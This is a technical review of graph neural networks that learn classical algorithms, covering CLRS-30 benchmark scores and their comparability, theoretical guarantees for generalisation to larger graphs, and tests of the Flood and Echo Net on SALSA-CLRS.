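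The gain may come mainly from the encoder rather than the reconstruction. With the old linear encoder, reconstruction helped only slightly, and only on some tasks. The new encoder also adds a round of messages between nodes to every step, which could by itself help on algorithms whose steps do not fit into one round.

### Scores from 2022 to 2026

Language models can now search for processor designs. In *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit a network's code and kept the versions that scored best. Each edit could change the operations or the way they fit together, but not both.

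| Source | Network | Average of all thirty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veličković and colleagues, 2022 | Message passing | 51.0% |
| Veličković and colleagues, 2022 | Pointer graph network | 52.3% |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2022 | Triplet messages and an update gate | 76.0% |
| Bohde and colleagues, 2024 | Gated memory | 82.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Design found by a language model | 83.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Reconstruction | 87.1% |
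| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Reconstruction with hidden hints | 88.4% |

The 2022 networks scored far above these averages at the training size. The message-passing network got 94.5% on bubble sort with 16 items, but 5.3% with 64.

The networks still perform poorly on some algorithms. The gated network scored 6% on quickselect, which finds the item of a given rank in a list, and 12% on Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matching. It also scored below 60% on strongly connected components, Floyd-Warshall and heapsort. The best reconstruction network averaged 75% on the two string algorithms but only 61% on the three search algorithms, which include quickselect. The gated network averaged 64% on the same three, so quickselect probably remains unsolved.

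### How far the scores are comparable

The rise from 52% to 76% in 2022 came from changes to training as well as a new processor. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the fixed training set with an endless supply of new examples that had between 4 and 16 nodes and varying numbers of edges. The original training inputs had 16 nodes. They also replaced the evenly spaced positions with random ones in the same order and, for eleven algorithms, turned a hint that never changes into an input. When they applied their improvements to the pointer graph network, its average over the eight families of algorithms rose from 50.8% to 69.3%, compared with 74.1% for their own processor.

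The later gains are also hard to attribute. Huang and colleagues retrained Ibarz and colleagues' network as a baseline and got 83.6%, almost eight points above the published figure and slightly above the newer gated network. They also describe their score as an average over the hints at every step, whereas the benchmark normally scores the final output. If that description is accurate, their figures cannot be compared directly with the others. Their gain over their own baseline is more informative than their place in the table.

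The methods were also tuned differently. The gated network uses a separate penalty strength for each algorithm, set from its training error. For hidden hints, Huang and colleagues tried five masking ratios and reported the best result. Picking the best of five noisy scores raises the reported score even when all five settings are equally good. With a standard deviation of two points, the expected increase is about 2.3 points, more than the 1.3 points that hiding hints added. The language-model search uses accuracy on larger inputs both to rank its candidates and to report its result, so its score may be too high unless the final test used fresh inputs.

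Random seeds, which determine the initial parameters and the order of the examples, can matter as much as the design. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* reports five runs of Ibarz and colleagues' network on finding articulation points, the nodes whose removal splits a graph. The mean score was 68%, with a standard deviation of 34 points, so someone who trains the network only once could get a score far from the mean. For example, four runs at 83% and one at 8% would give about the same mean and standard deviation.

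Averages over all thirty algorithms also depend on the mix of tasks. Graph algorithms make up twelve of the thirty and account for about two thirds of the gain from reconstruction with hidden hints. If each of the eight algorithm families counted equally, the best network's average would fall from 88.4% to 85.1%.

Micro-F1 also does not measure how many graphs a network gets entirely right. The gated network scores 99.2% on Bellman-Ford, which would mean about 59% of graphs are entirely right if errors were independent, and more if errors cluster in certain graphs.

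### What dense graphs hide

CLRS-30 barely tests the broadcast and convergecast schedule. Its standard processor connects all pairs of nodes, so distances in the input graph hardly matter. On any 64-node graph, it sends 4,096 messages per round, including each node's message to itself.

Restricting messages to the edges of the input graph would not help much, because most of the test graphs are dense. An edge joins each pair of nodes with probability one half. Two nodes are more than two hops apart only if they share no edge and have no common neighbour among the other 62 nodes, which has probability $0.5 \times 0.75^{62}$, or about one in 110 million. A breadth-first search therefore almost always reaches the whole graph in two rounds. Deep Sets, whose nodes exchange no messages, scored 98.6% on breadth-first search in the 2022 baselines, helped by a decoder that compares pairs of nodes.

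On such a graph, two standard rounds send about 4,000 messages and one phase of the Flood and Echo Net sends about 3,000, a far smaller saving than on the earlier path of 100 nodes. Measuring the schedule's benefit requires sparse graphs with long distances between nodes, such as those in the later benchmark SALSA-CLRS.

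## Choosing training data that guarantee correct results on larger graphs

The CLRS-30 scores come from inputs of 64 nodes, and even a perfect score would not guarantee a correct answer on 1,000 nodes. Researchers have proved two kinds of guarantee for larger graphs. Wittig and colleagues bound the error of a GNN trained on a few small graphs, building on *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, by Nerem, Chen and colleagues. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues guarantee exact results by training on a single node's instructions.

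| | Wittig and colleagues | Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | Small graphs with correct answers | Binary instructions for one node |
| Guarantee | A limit on the error | Exact output, with high probability |
| Does the proof cover gradient descent? | No | Yes, for infinitely wide networks |
| Main restriction | Fixed number of rounds | Limited number of neighbours per node |

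### Covering the space of inputs

To illustrate the first argument, suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the training points are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Every input is then within 0.05 of a training point. If neither the network's output nor the correct answer changes faster than the input, and the network is wrong by at most 0.01 at the training points, its error anywhere is at most 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.11. Without a limit on how sharply its output can vary, the network could fit all ten points and still be very wrong between them.

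For graphs, an input $x$ is a graph together with the node whose output the network has to predict. The proof needs a measure of distance between such inputs and a cover, which is a finite set of training inputs such that every possible input lies within a distance $r$ of one of them. Let $f$ be the trained network, $f^*$ the correct function and $x_i$ the training input nearest to $x$. Then

$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|$$

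If the outputs of $f$ and $f^*$ change by at most $B$ and $B^*$ times the distance between two inputs, the first term is at most $Br$ and the last at most $B^*r$. The middle term is the error on one training example. The training loss is the average of these errors over $N$ examples. If it equals $\epsilon'$, the middle term is at most $N\epsilon'$, because a single example could account for all of the loss. With 1,000 examples, an average error of 0.0001 allows an error of 0.1 on one of them. If $B = B^* = 1$ and $r = 0.025$, the three terms then sum to at most 0.15.

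To keep $B$ small, Wittig and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, $\eta \max(0, B - B^*)$, where $\eta$ sets its strength. They use a value of $B$ computed from the network's weights. In a plain feedforward network, for example, if one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, then $B = 6$.

The theorem also assumes that the network can approximate the correct function as closely as desired without $B$ exceeding $B^*$. This is hard to show for ordinary feedforward networks, because the computed value of $B$ can be much larger than the true rate of change. Wittig and colleagues point to special architectures that avoid the problem, and prove a variant of the theorem for functions that need a larger $B$.

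### Why a finite cover can exist

A finite training set can cover graphs of unlimited size here because the number of rounds is fixed, so only nodes within that many hops affect a node's output. The aggregators are means, minimums, maximums and normalised sums, whose values do not grow with the number of neighbours.

If a node computes the maximum over neighbours whose values lie between 0 and 1, rounding every value to the nearest tenth changes that maximum by at most 0.05. The 11 possible rounded values form only 2,047 non-empty sets, so the same 2,047 neighbourhoods cover a node with any number of neighbours.

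A finite cover can still be far too large to use. With the node's own value included, there are 11 × 2,047 = 22,517 cases after one round. In a second round, each neighbour can be in any of these cases, so the same counting gives up to $2^{22{,}517}$ sets, a number with almost 6,800 digits. A better-chosen cover would be smaller, but Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that covers can take a lot of computation to find, and their general theorem does not construct one.

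The guarantee for graphs of any size also covers only a fixed number of rounds. On a path of 100 nodes, a network trained for two steps of Bellman-Ford reproduces those two steps correctly, but almost every node still has the placeholder value for infinity.

Algorithms in which distant nodes matter less and less suit the theorem better. Wittig and colleagues use the example of PageRank, which scores a node by the scores of the nodes linked to it. If each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.85, then 29 steps bring it below 1% on a graph of any size. (Their printed formula divides by the receiving node's own degree, which leaves every node at its starting value of 1. The argument does work for averaging rules in which each node also mixes in a fixed input of its own.)

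### A few short paths for Bellman-Ford

For Bellman-Ford, there is no need to search for a cover, because the proofs specify the training graphs. Nerem and colleagues began with a network that has one round and five parameters:

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(p \min_{u \in N(v)} \sigma\big(a\,x_u + c\,w_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, $x_u$ is a neighbour's current distance and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge. As in the usual recurrence, each node counts as its own neighbour. The network performs a Bellman-Ford step if $pa = pc = 1$ and $pb_1 + b_2 = 0$, for instance with $a = c = 2$, $p = 0.5$ and no biases. Nerem and colleagues proved that eight paths of one or two edges are enough to determine these values. If the network's error is below $\epsilon/20$ at every node of the eight paths, its error on any graph is at most $\epsilon(d+1)$, where $d$ is the correct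 value after one step.

For $K$ steps, Nerem and colleagues added a penalty on the number of nonzero parameters. With $K$ rounds and MLPs of $m$ layers, the algorithm needs $2mK + K$ such parameters, which is ten when $K$ and $m$ are both 2. A network whose loss is close to the minimum can have no more than ten, so it cannot implement a different rule. However, gradient descent cannot work with this penalty, because moving a parameter from 0.5 to 0.4 does not change the count. In their experiments, they instead penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which their theorem does not cover.

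Wittig and colleagues proved a result for a penalty of that kind, with larger weights on the later layers, since those affect more of the output. It also needs fewer training graphs, only $K+1$ paths of $K$ edges each. For two steps and a chosen length of 50, they are:

| Start value of the first node | Length of edge 1 | Length of edge 2 | Correct distance at the far end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
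| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

All other nodes start at a large number that stands for infinity. To see why three paths are enough, suppose the network's weights are not negative and its biases are zero. On a path with start value $z_0$ and edge lengths $z_1$ and $z_2$, the network then outputs $\gamma_0 z_0 + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2$ for some factors $\gamma$, and each training path isolates one factor. For example, if $\gamma_1$ is 0.9, the output on the second path is 45 instead of 50. Once all three factors are close to 1, the network adds lengths correctly along any two edges, and the built-in minimum picks the shortest route. The penalty pushes biases and negative weights towards zero, while the training error keeps the factors from shrinking too.

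The theorem states that if the training loss is within $\epsilon \le 1/2$ of its lowest possible value, then for every node $v$ of every graph with non-negative edge lengths,

$$|h_v - d_v| \le \epsilon\,(d_v + 1)$$

where $d_v$ is the correct distance after $K$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 99 is wrong by at most 1. The theorem also covers $K$ rounds of flooding, which is Bellman-Ford with every edge length set to 0. Nodes that the flood has reached then hold a value near 0, and the others keep the large number.

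The proof also gives the lowest possible loss, $\eta m(K^2+3K)$. A builder can therefore check whether a trained network's loss is close enough to this minimum for the guarantee to hold, regardless of how the network was trained.

### Tests on 64 to 1,024 nodes

Wittig and colleagues trained networks on two steps of Bellman-Ford. One training set contained the three paths above. An extended set added paths with the lengths halved and doubled, and a graph with several routes to the same node. The test graphs had edge lengths between 1 and 100. The score is the average of $|h_v - d_v|/(d_v+1)$, so lower is better.

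| Test graphs | 64 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random graphs, each pair joined with probability 0.1 | 0.0034 | 0.0038 |
| Mixture including random, star, complete and path-based graphs | 0.0032 | 0.0033 |

The error hardly depended on graph size, as in the earlier test on random graphs of limited degree. A score of 0.0033 means an error of about 0.33 on a distance of 99. On the real citation networks Cora and Citeseer, the scores were about 0.008.

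With these settings, the lowest possible loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, and the trained networks reached 2.054 on average. If the theorem applied, this gap would limit the score to at most 0.054. The measured errors were about one-sixteenth of that bound.

The number of steps mattered more than the number of nodes. A two-round network predicting three steps scored 1.54 on the 64-node mixture, because it receives no information from nodes three hops away. A three-round network scored 0.0075. Applying the two-round network twice to predict four steps scored 0.0040, so repetition can bring in information from more distant nodes, though errors still compound over many uses.

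The special penalty did only slightly better than an ordinary penalty on absolute values, which gave scores on the mixture of 0.0061 at 64 nodes and 0.0056 at 1,024. A penalty based on squares gave 0.034 and 0.037 and varied greatly between runs. The comparison includes no network trained without a penalty, so it does not show how much the result depends on having one.

### Limits of the first guarantee

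The theorem requires enormous settings. The penalty strength $\eta$ and the training length $x$ have to satisfy

$$\eta \ge 2K e^{m(K^2+3K)}, \qquad x \ge 4mKN\eta$$

For two steps, two-layer MLPs and three training examples, $\eta$ must be at least 1.9 billion and $x$ at least 93 billion. The experiments used $\eta = 0.1$ and $x = 50$. With the required $\eta$, the lowest possible loss is about 39 billion, and the trained network's loss must be within 0.5 of that minimum. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 4,096 apart, so ordinary training software could not detect a difference of 0.5. For ten steps, the required $\eta$ would have 115 digits.

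Wittig and colleagues describe two ways around this. One is to use a network without biases. Then $\eta$ no longer has to be large, though the error bound contains an unspecified constant. The other is to include every path twice, with lengths $x$ and $2x$. A bias $b$ adds the same amount to both outputs, so the network can only get both right if $\gamma x + b = x$ and $2\gamma x + b = 2x$, which forces $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 0$. They only sketch the proof for this version.

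The proof also assumes that each node takes a minimum over single numbers, but the trained networks used vectors of 16 numbers in the first round. With several numbers, the network could take each minimum from a different neighbour and compute a distance shorter than any real route. Wittig and colleagues conjecture that adding one training graph with many equally long routes would prevent this. The low test errors are good evidence for the training method, but the theorem as it stands does not explain them.

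Neither group proves that gradient descent reaches a low enough loss. Nerem and colleagues say they show that a network will converge to the correct parameters, but their theorem covers only networks whose loss is already near the minimum. The evidence that training reaches such a loss comes from experiments on few steps.

The general theorem does not apply to sums with no upper limit. Suppose a network must output the number of neighbours a node has, and its output may change by at most $B$ times the distance between inputs. Nodes with different numbers of neighbours have outputs that differ by at least 1, so their inputs must be at least $1/B$ apart. Within any smaller radius, a training example covers only nodes with the same number of neighbours, so no finite training set covers all nodes. Counting nodes by convergecast has the same problem, because the total has no upper limit.

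This does not prove that a network cannot learn to count. A network that multiplies the number of neighbours by a single weight could learn the weight from one example. But if the weight came out as 1.001, the answer for a node with a million neighbours would be wrong by 1,000. In that case, no fixed limit on the absolute error could hold for graphs of every size, although a limit on the relative error still could.

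### Training on one node's instructions

A small relative error is not good enough for an algorithm that runs for thousands of steps. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues round after every step to remove errors. They also analyse training by gradient descent in infinitely wide two-layer networks, for which an existing theory gives a formula for the outcome.

Each node in their GNN stores a vector of bits with a private part and a message part. An instruction pairs a particular setting of a few bits with the bits that the node should write in response. The training set consists entirely of such instructions and contains no graphs. After training many small networks on the same instructions from different random starting points, the GNN repeats three operations:

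1. At every node, each small network predicts the new bits, and the GNN averages the predictions.
2. It rounds the averages, so that a bit becomes 1 if its average is positive and 0 otherwise.
3. Each node keeps its private part and adds up its own message part and those of its neighbours.

Summing would mix up the messages if two neighbours of a node wrote to the same place, so the message part has numbered slots. Each node writes only to the slot with its own number, and no two nodes within two hops share a number. If every node has at most $D$ neighbours, at most $D^2$ other nodes lie within two hops, so $D^2+1$ slots are enough. The designer has to assign these numbers before the run.

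### Two nodes computing an AND

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues illustrate the method with two connected nodes that each hold one bit. Both have to compute the logical AND of the two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The left node writes to the first slot and the right node to the second. If both hold a 1, the run goes as follows:

| | Slots at the left node | Slots at the right node | AND bit at both nodes |
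| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 |
| Each node copies its bit to its own slot | 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 |
| The nodes add up their message parts | 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 |
| Each node checks its slots | | | 1 |

If the right node holds a 0, both nodes have 1 0 in their slots after the exchange. No instruction sets the AND bit for that pattern, so it stays 0. The training set needs an instruction to copy a bit into each slot and one to set the AND bit when both slots hold a 1. It also needs instructions to keep old values, because any bit that no instruction writes becomes 0.

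### Why the method needs many networks

The outputs of a single trained network vary with its random starting point, but their mean has the correct sign for every bit. Suppose the mean for some bit is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1. One network would round this bit wrongly almost half the time. The average of 2,500 networks has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the mean is five standard deviations above zero and an error is very unlikely. The GNN needs so many networks because it has to get every bit right at every node in every repetition.

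The mean has the correct sign only if few instructions write to the same bit, because each instruction that does not apply pulls the bits it would have set slightly down. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues tested this on star graphs in which an outer node sends a message to the centre. When the instructions for all the slots wrote directly to the centre's memory, the centre failed to record the message in stars of nine or more nodes. The failures stopped when the researchers passed the message along a chain of slots, which took extra steps but meant that only the last slot wrote to memory.

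### Flooding and other LOCAL algorithms

For flooding a message of $l$ bits, the training set has size of order $lD^2$. The exact number of instructions is $4l(D^2+1) + l$, which is 21 for a one-bit message and at most two neighbours per node, and 328 for eight bits and three neighbours. The size of the graph does not appear in this formula. If the graph has $n$ nodes and diameter $d$, the number of small networks is of order

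$$l^2D^4 + lD^2 \log(nD^2d)$$

so it grows only slowly with the number of nodes. Doubling the permitted number of neighbours, however, multiplies the first term by 16.

The number of repetitions is at most $(d+1)(D^2+4)$. On a row of 100 nodes, this bound is 800, compared with 99 rounds for ordinary flooding. Most of the extra repetitions move the message through the chain of slots inside each node. Nodes that have the message also keep sending it in every repetition, so the network floods the graph but sends more messages than a single wave would.

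The general theorem applies to every algorithm in the LOCAL model, which normally allows messages of any length, provided that memory and message size are limited and no node has more than $D$ neighbours. The training set grows in proportion to the size of a node's state and messages and to the square of $D$. An algorithm with $L$ rounds takes $(\tau+4)L$ repetitions, where $\tau$ is the number of steps a Turing machine needs to do a node's work in one round. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time.

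Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues therefore also wrote shorter, direct instructions for breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford. These algorithms need a unique identifier for every node, so eight-bit identifiers limit the graph to 255 nodes. Depth-first search is hard to learn with standard training, but it causes no special difficulty here because the instructions specify every step.

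### What the experiments tested

The experiments with trained networks covered only flooding, because the other algorithms needed too many networks for the available hardware. Most experiments used trees of seven nodes, which have only eleven possible shapes. Accuracy rose to 100% as the number of networks increased. A further test used random graphs of 5 to 20 nodes with one-bit messages. The number of networks calculated to guarantee success is in the thousands even when $l$ or $D$ is below ten, but the trained networks reached full accuracy with considerably fewer.

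Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues also checked the instructions for all four algorithms on 100 random graphs of two to seven nodes. They used the formula for infinitely wide networks instead of trained networks, and every answer was correct. They used the same formula to test parts of the design on complete graphs of up to 15 nodes. The full design stayed exact, but versions that left out the rounding, or applied it only after adding up the messages, made more errors as the graphs grew. None of these tests went beyond 20 nodes, so the claim about large graphs rests on the proof.

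### What is left for the network to learn

Anyone who can write the instructions already has a working program. A table with 21 rows could flood a graph exactly without any training, so the network has little left to discover. The theorem does not show that a GNN can discover flooding from examples of inputs and answers, let alone find an algorithm that nobody has written down.

With one-bit messages and two neighbours, a node's vector has 21 bits and about two million possible settings. The training set contains 21 examples, each with a single instruction active, yet the averaged networks also respond correctly when several instructions apply at once. Loukas's theorem about LOCAL algorithms showed that suitable parameters exist, and in this setting gradient descent provably finds them, at least for infinitely wide networks. Rounding keeps the results exact over long runs.

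The Bellman-Ford paths of Wittig and colleagues reveal less about the algorithm, because their labels are distances and the network must learn to add lengths. The designer still supplies the minimum operation and the number of rounds, and must know the algorithm well enough to choose paths that expose every possible mistake.

For tasks similar to shortest paths, a builder can easily add small training graphs that each isolate one quantity, at two scales, and use an ordinary penalty on absolute values, which worked nearly as well as the special one. For a task with no known algorithm, a builder can't use either theorem to choose the training examples.

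## Testing on larger graphs: what the broadcast schedule gains and loses

The guarantees for larger graphs do not cover the Flood and Echo Net, so its broadcast schedule has to be judged by tests. Mathys and colleagues published two sets of tests in 2023 and 2024. One uses three small tasks in which information has to cross the whole graph, and the other uses a benchmark of six algorithms. The schedule did far better on the small tasks than on the benchmark.

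### Three tasks with yes-or-no answers

Every node has to answer a question about itself:

- Prefix sum: is the sum of the random bits in the row, up to and including this node's, even?
- Distance: a random graph has one marked node. Is this node an even number of hops away from it?
- Path finding: does this node of a random tree lie on the path between the two marked nodes?

Predicting only whether a sum or distance is even keeps the values small, so a network does not fail just because these numbers grow with the graph.

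All the networks trained on 1,024 graphs of 10 nodes. The Flood and Echo Net ran two phases, GIN ran five rounds, and the recurrent GNN of Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer ran 1.2 rounds per node. The table gives graph accuracy on graphs of 100 and 1,000 nodes, averaged over five training runs.

| Network | Prefix sum, 100 / 1,000 | Distance, 100 / 1,000 | Path finding, 100 / 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
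| GIN | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 4% / 0% |
| Recurrent GNN | 66% / 40% | 45% / 0% | 93% / 79% |
| Flood and Echo, origin from the task | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 89% |
| Flood and Echo, random origin | 99% / 89% | 1% / 0% | 77% / 48% |
| Flood and Echo, every node as origin | 96% / – | 14% / – | 87% / – |

(The paper's main table has the distance and path-finding results the other way round, but its appendix uses the order given here. The appendix is almost certainly right. On 1,000 nodes, GIN labelled 53% of nodes correctly on one task and 95% on the other. Guessing gives about half on distance, while always answering "no" gives a high score on path finding, because few nodes of a large tree lie on the path.)

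GIN scores low on prefix sum because it runs for five rounds. In that time, only the first six nodes in the row can receive all the bits they need, and predictions for the rest can be no better than chance. The best possible node accuracy is therefore 80% on 10 nodes and 53% on 100, and GIN scored 78% and 53%.

The recurrent GNN has enough rounds, but its results varied greatly between training runs. It averaged 40% on 1,000-node rows with a standard deviation of 52 points, roughly what two perfect runs and three complete failures would give. So this design can probably solve the task on long rows, but training does not reliably produce a model that does.

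### When the origin is in the wrong place

When the same wave started from a random origin, it got almost no graph entirely right on the distance task. This is probably because a shortest route from the marked node can switch several times between approaching a random origin and moving away from it, and two phases allow only a few switches. In a tree, the route between two nodes switches at most once, from approaching the origin to moving away from it.

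For path finding, a single convergecast is enough from any origin. Each node counts the marked nodes among itself and the nodes that report through it. A node is on the path if its count is one, or if its count is two and no single child reported both. The 77% for a random origin is therefore due to training not finding this method, rather than to missing information.

Using every node as the origin also gives the network the information it needs for the distance task, because a signal from the marked node can reach each origin by a shortest route. But the network got only 14% of the graphs entirely right, as it still has to learn a suitable rule.

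Mathys and colleagues also tested how much the random choice of origin affects accuracy. They ran five trained networks on 1,000 prefix-sum graphs of 100 nodes, 50 times each with new random origins. Three networks were correct on every graph in every run. The other two were correct on an average of 96% and 75% of graphs, with standard deviations below one percentage point across the 50 runs, so the differences between networks came mainly from training.

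### High node accuracy, low graph accuracy

On the 100-node distance task, the recurrent GNN got 95% of nodes right, but it got every node right in only 45% of graphs. If its errors were independent, that second figure would be about 0.6%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain graphs or training runs.

Unequal class sizes can also raise node accuracy. In the path-finding task, a network that outputs "no" for every node is right about most of them, but it gets every graph wrong because the two marked nodes are on the path. GIN reaches 95% node accuracy on 1,000-node graphs but gets no graph entirely right, which is consistent with this.

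Graph accuracy is usually the relevant measure for an algorithm, since one wrong node can break a route. Node accuracy is still useful for comparing networks that almost never get a whole graph right, as happens on most tasks in the larger benchmark.

### Tasks that the 1-WL test cannot solve

Six further data sets test the theorem that the Flood and Echo Net can distinguish graphs that the 1-WL test cannot. In one, the network has to identify the ten kinds of ring with extra edges used in the proof. GIN classified 10% of the graphs correctly, the same as guessing, and the Flood and Echo Net classified 100% correctly from a single origin. The training and test sets contain the same ten graphs with their nodes numbered differently, so this does not test generalisation.

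Finding the nodes that belong to a triangle is a better test. The training graphs had 20 nodes and the test graphs had 100. GIN got 78%, while the broadcast schedule got 92% with a single origin and 100% with every node as the origin. Using every node as the origin works so well because the schedule has a separate exchange for edges that join two neighbours of the origin, and each such edge forms a triangle with the origin.

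### SALSA-CLRS

*SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) adapts the CLRS-30 benchmark to sparse graphs. Three of its four authors also worked on the Flood and Echo Net. Messages travel only along the input graph's edges, so a graph of 32,768 nodes needs less than 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Connecting all pairs of nodes would require more than a billion messages per round.

The benchmark keeps four algorithms from CLRS-30: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm and Prim's algorithm, which is used here to find the spanning tree with the largest total weight. It adds two distributed algorithms. One finds a maximal independent set, a set of nodes with no edges between them that can't be extended by adding another node. The other computes the eccentricity of a source, the distance to its farthest node, by flooding the graph and echoing the largest distance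 back.

The training set has 10,000 random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes, and the largest test graphs have 1,600. There are three kinds of test graph:

- Random graphs have just enough edges to stay connected with high probability.
- Small-world graphs are rings in which each node also connects to nearby nodes, with a few edges redirected at random.
- Delaunay graphs connect random points in the plane by triangles, so edges mostly join nearby points.

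Minder and colleagues tested GIN, the recurrent GNN, and PGN, which is a version of the pointer graph network that uses the graph's own edges instead of learned pointers. The table compares the best result from these models without hints to the result from one phase of the Flood and Echo Net, on random graphs of 1,600 nodes.

| Task | Node accuracy, Flood and Echo | Node accuracy, best baseline | Graph accuracy, Flood and Echo | Graph accuracy, same baseline |
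| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth-first search | 99.6% | 99.2% (recurrent) | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| Eccentricity | – | – | 81.5% | 64.6% (PGN) |
| Depth-first search | 26.2% | 25.8% (PGN) | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths (Dijkstra) | 59.6% | 92.2% (PGN) | 0% | 0% |
| Independent set | 87.4% | 98.9% (PGN) | 0% | 2.0% |
| Spanning tree | 48.9% | 72.9% (GIN) | 0% | 0% |

Eccentricity is one number for the whole graph, so it has no node accuracy. An appendix table by Mathys and colleagues lists the baselines' graph accuracies as node accuracies. As a result, the Flood and Echo Net appears to beat them by 99.6% to less than 1% on breadth-first search, when the real lead is 0.4 points.

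That small lead still matters, because on graphs with 1,600 nodes the Flood and Echo Net averages about six errors per graph and the recurrent GNN about thirteen. Both make too many errors to replace the algorithm.

### Other graphs and the effect of hints

Which model is more accurate depends on the kind of graph. For breadth-first search on 1,600-node small-world graphs, the Flood and Echo Net got 86.8% of nodes right and the recurrent GNN got 82.1%. On Delaunay graphs, the recurrent GNN did better, with 55.6% to the Flood and Echo Net's 50.4%.

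On eccentricity, PGN without hints scored 100% on random graphs of 80, 160 and 800 nodes, where the Flood and Echo Net scored between 97% and 99%. It fell behind only at 1,600 nodes, where training with hints raised PGN's score to 83.0%, slightly above the Flood and Echo Net's. On small-world graphs of 1,600 nodes, the Flood and Echo Net led with 35.9% against at most 15.2%. On Delaunay graphs of 800 nodes or more, every network scored zero.

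Distances probably explain much of this pattern. By a rough calculation, the farthest node in a 1,600-node random graph is usually only four to seven hops from the source, not much farther than in the training graphs. In a Delaunay graph of that size, it is tens of hops away. The random graphs therefore test mainly size, while the Delaunay graphs also test distance. Eccentricity is harder still on Delaunay graphs because the network has to output larger numbers than any in the training data, as Minder and colleagues also point out.

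Hints did not help consistently. They raised PGN's depth-first search accuracy from 74.2% to 82.0% on graphs with 16 nodes, but lowered it from 25.8% to 23.1% on graphs with 1,600.

### Running more phases

A single phase suits a task in which messages need to travel out and back only once. Mathys and colleagues therefore also trained the network with more phases on two of the tasks where it had done badly. The table gives node accuracy on graphs with 1,600 nodes.

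| Phases | Independent set, random graphs | Shortest paths, random graphs | Shortest paths, small-world | Shortest paths, Delaunay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87.4% | 59.5% | 71.7% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 89.3% | 69.5% | 76.4% | 66.0% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 81.1% | 80.5% | 65.4% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 81.6% | 78.7% | 59.6% |
| 16 | 99.4% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| PGN, for comparison | 98.9% | 92.2% | 72.5% | 51.0% |

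With eight phases, graph accuracy on independent sets rose from zero to 12.9%, compared with PGN's 2.0%. One phase is too few because the reference algorithm requires repeated exchanges between neighbours, and the wave has to cross the whole graph and return for each exchange. In the algorithm, each node draws a random number. If its number is smaller than all its neighbours' numbers, it joins the set and notifies them. The nodes that joined and their neighbours then drop out, and the rest repeat the procedure.

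On shortest paths, adding phases closed about two thirds of the gap to PGN on random graphs, but phases beyond the fourth didn't help further. With two or more phases, the network beat PGN on the other two kinds of graph, and on Delaunay graphs it did so even with one. No network got any 1,600-node graph entirely right on this task.

Adding phases also removes the savings in messages. Eight phases send as many messages as 8 to 16 standard rounds, depending on how many edges join nodes equally far from the origin. Random graphs of this size usually have a diameter below ten, so a standard network could spread information across the whole graph with a similar number of messages. The wave still sends fewer messages than a baseline that runs one round per step of Dijkstra's algorithm, because that algorithm handles the 1,600 nodes one at a time.

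On spanning trees, one phase scored 24 points below the best baseline on random graphs and 10 to 12 points below it on the other two kinds. Prim's algorithm has to compare candidates across the graph for every node it adds, so sending messages out and back only once suits it poorly. Mathys and colleagues give no results for more phases on this task.

### How much of the answer the schedule contains

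An ordinary breadth-first search supplies the wave's distances in advance, so the schedule contains part of the answer to several of the tasks on which it did well. This is an inference from the algorithm, and Mathys and colleagues did not measure how much these distances contributed to the results.

On the distance task, the precomputed distances determine the answer. A program that checks whether each distance is even would be right on graphs of any size, and the network only has to switch between "yes" and "no" at each outward step. For eccentricity, the network still has to count and output the number of steps the wave takes before it turns back.

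For breadth-first search, the distances narrow the choice of each node's parent to its neighbours nearer the source. By a rough calculation, picking one of these at random would get about 60% of nodes right on the 1,600-node random graphs and at least about half on Delaunay graphs. The network gets 99.6% right on random graphs, so it must also have learned the benchmark's tie-breaking rule. On Delaunay graphs it gets 50.4%, which is no better than guessing.

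Prefix sum gives the clearest evidence that the schedule helps. The bits are random, so the distances contain no information about the answer. The schedule determines when each node updates and which neighbour it uses, and with it the network was correct on every 1,000-node row. Path finding is similar, since distances from one marked node do not show where the other one is.

### Controls that would separate the causes

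The Flood and Echo Net differs from the baselines in several ways at once, and four comparisons would help to separate them:

- Give the recurrent GNN each node's distance from the origin as an input. If it then matches the Flood and Echo Net, the precomputed distances explain the gain and the wave is unnecessary.
- Let all nodes send in every round, but use separate functions for messages from nearer, equally distant and farther neighbours. This keeps the sense of direction and removes the timing.
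- Match the number of sequential steps. On a 1,000-node graph, the recurrent GNN ran 1,200 rounds even where the distances were short, and the unnecessary rounds may have caused errors, as Tang and colleagues suspected in their own tests. The opposite problem may affect SALSA-CLRS, where one phase takes about ten steps on a random graph and a baseline that follows Prim's algorithm may take more than a thousand.
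- Move the origin and keep everything else the same. The random-origin results already do this, and they show that a wave from the wrong node can be almost useless.

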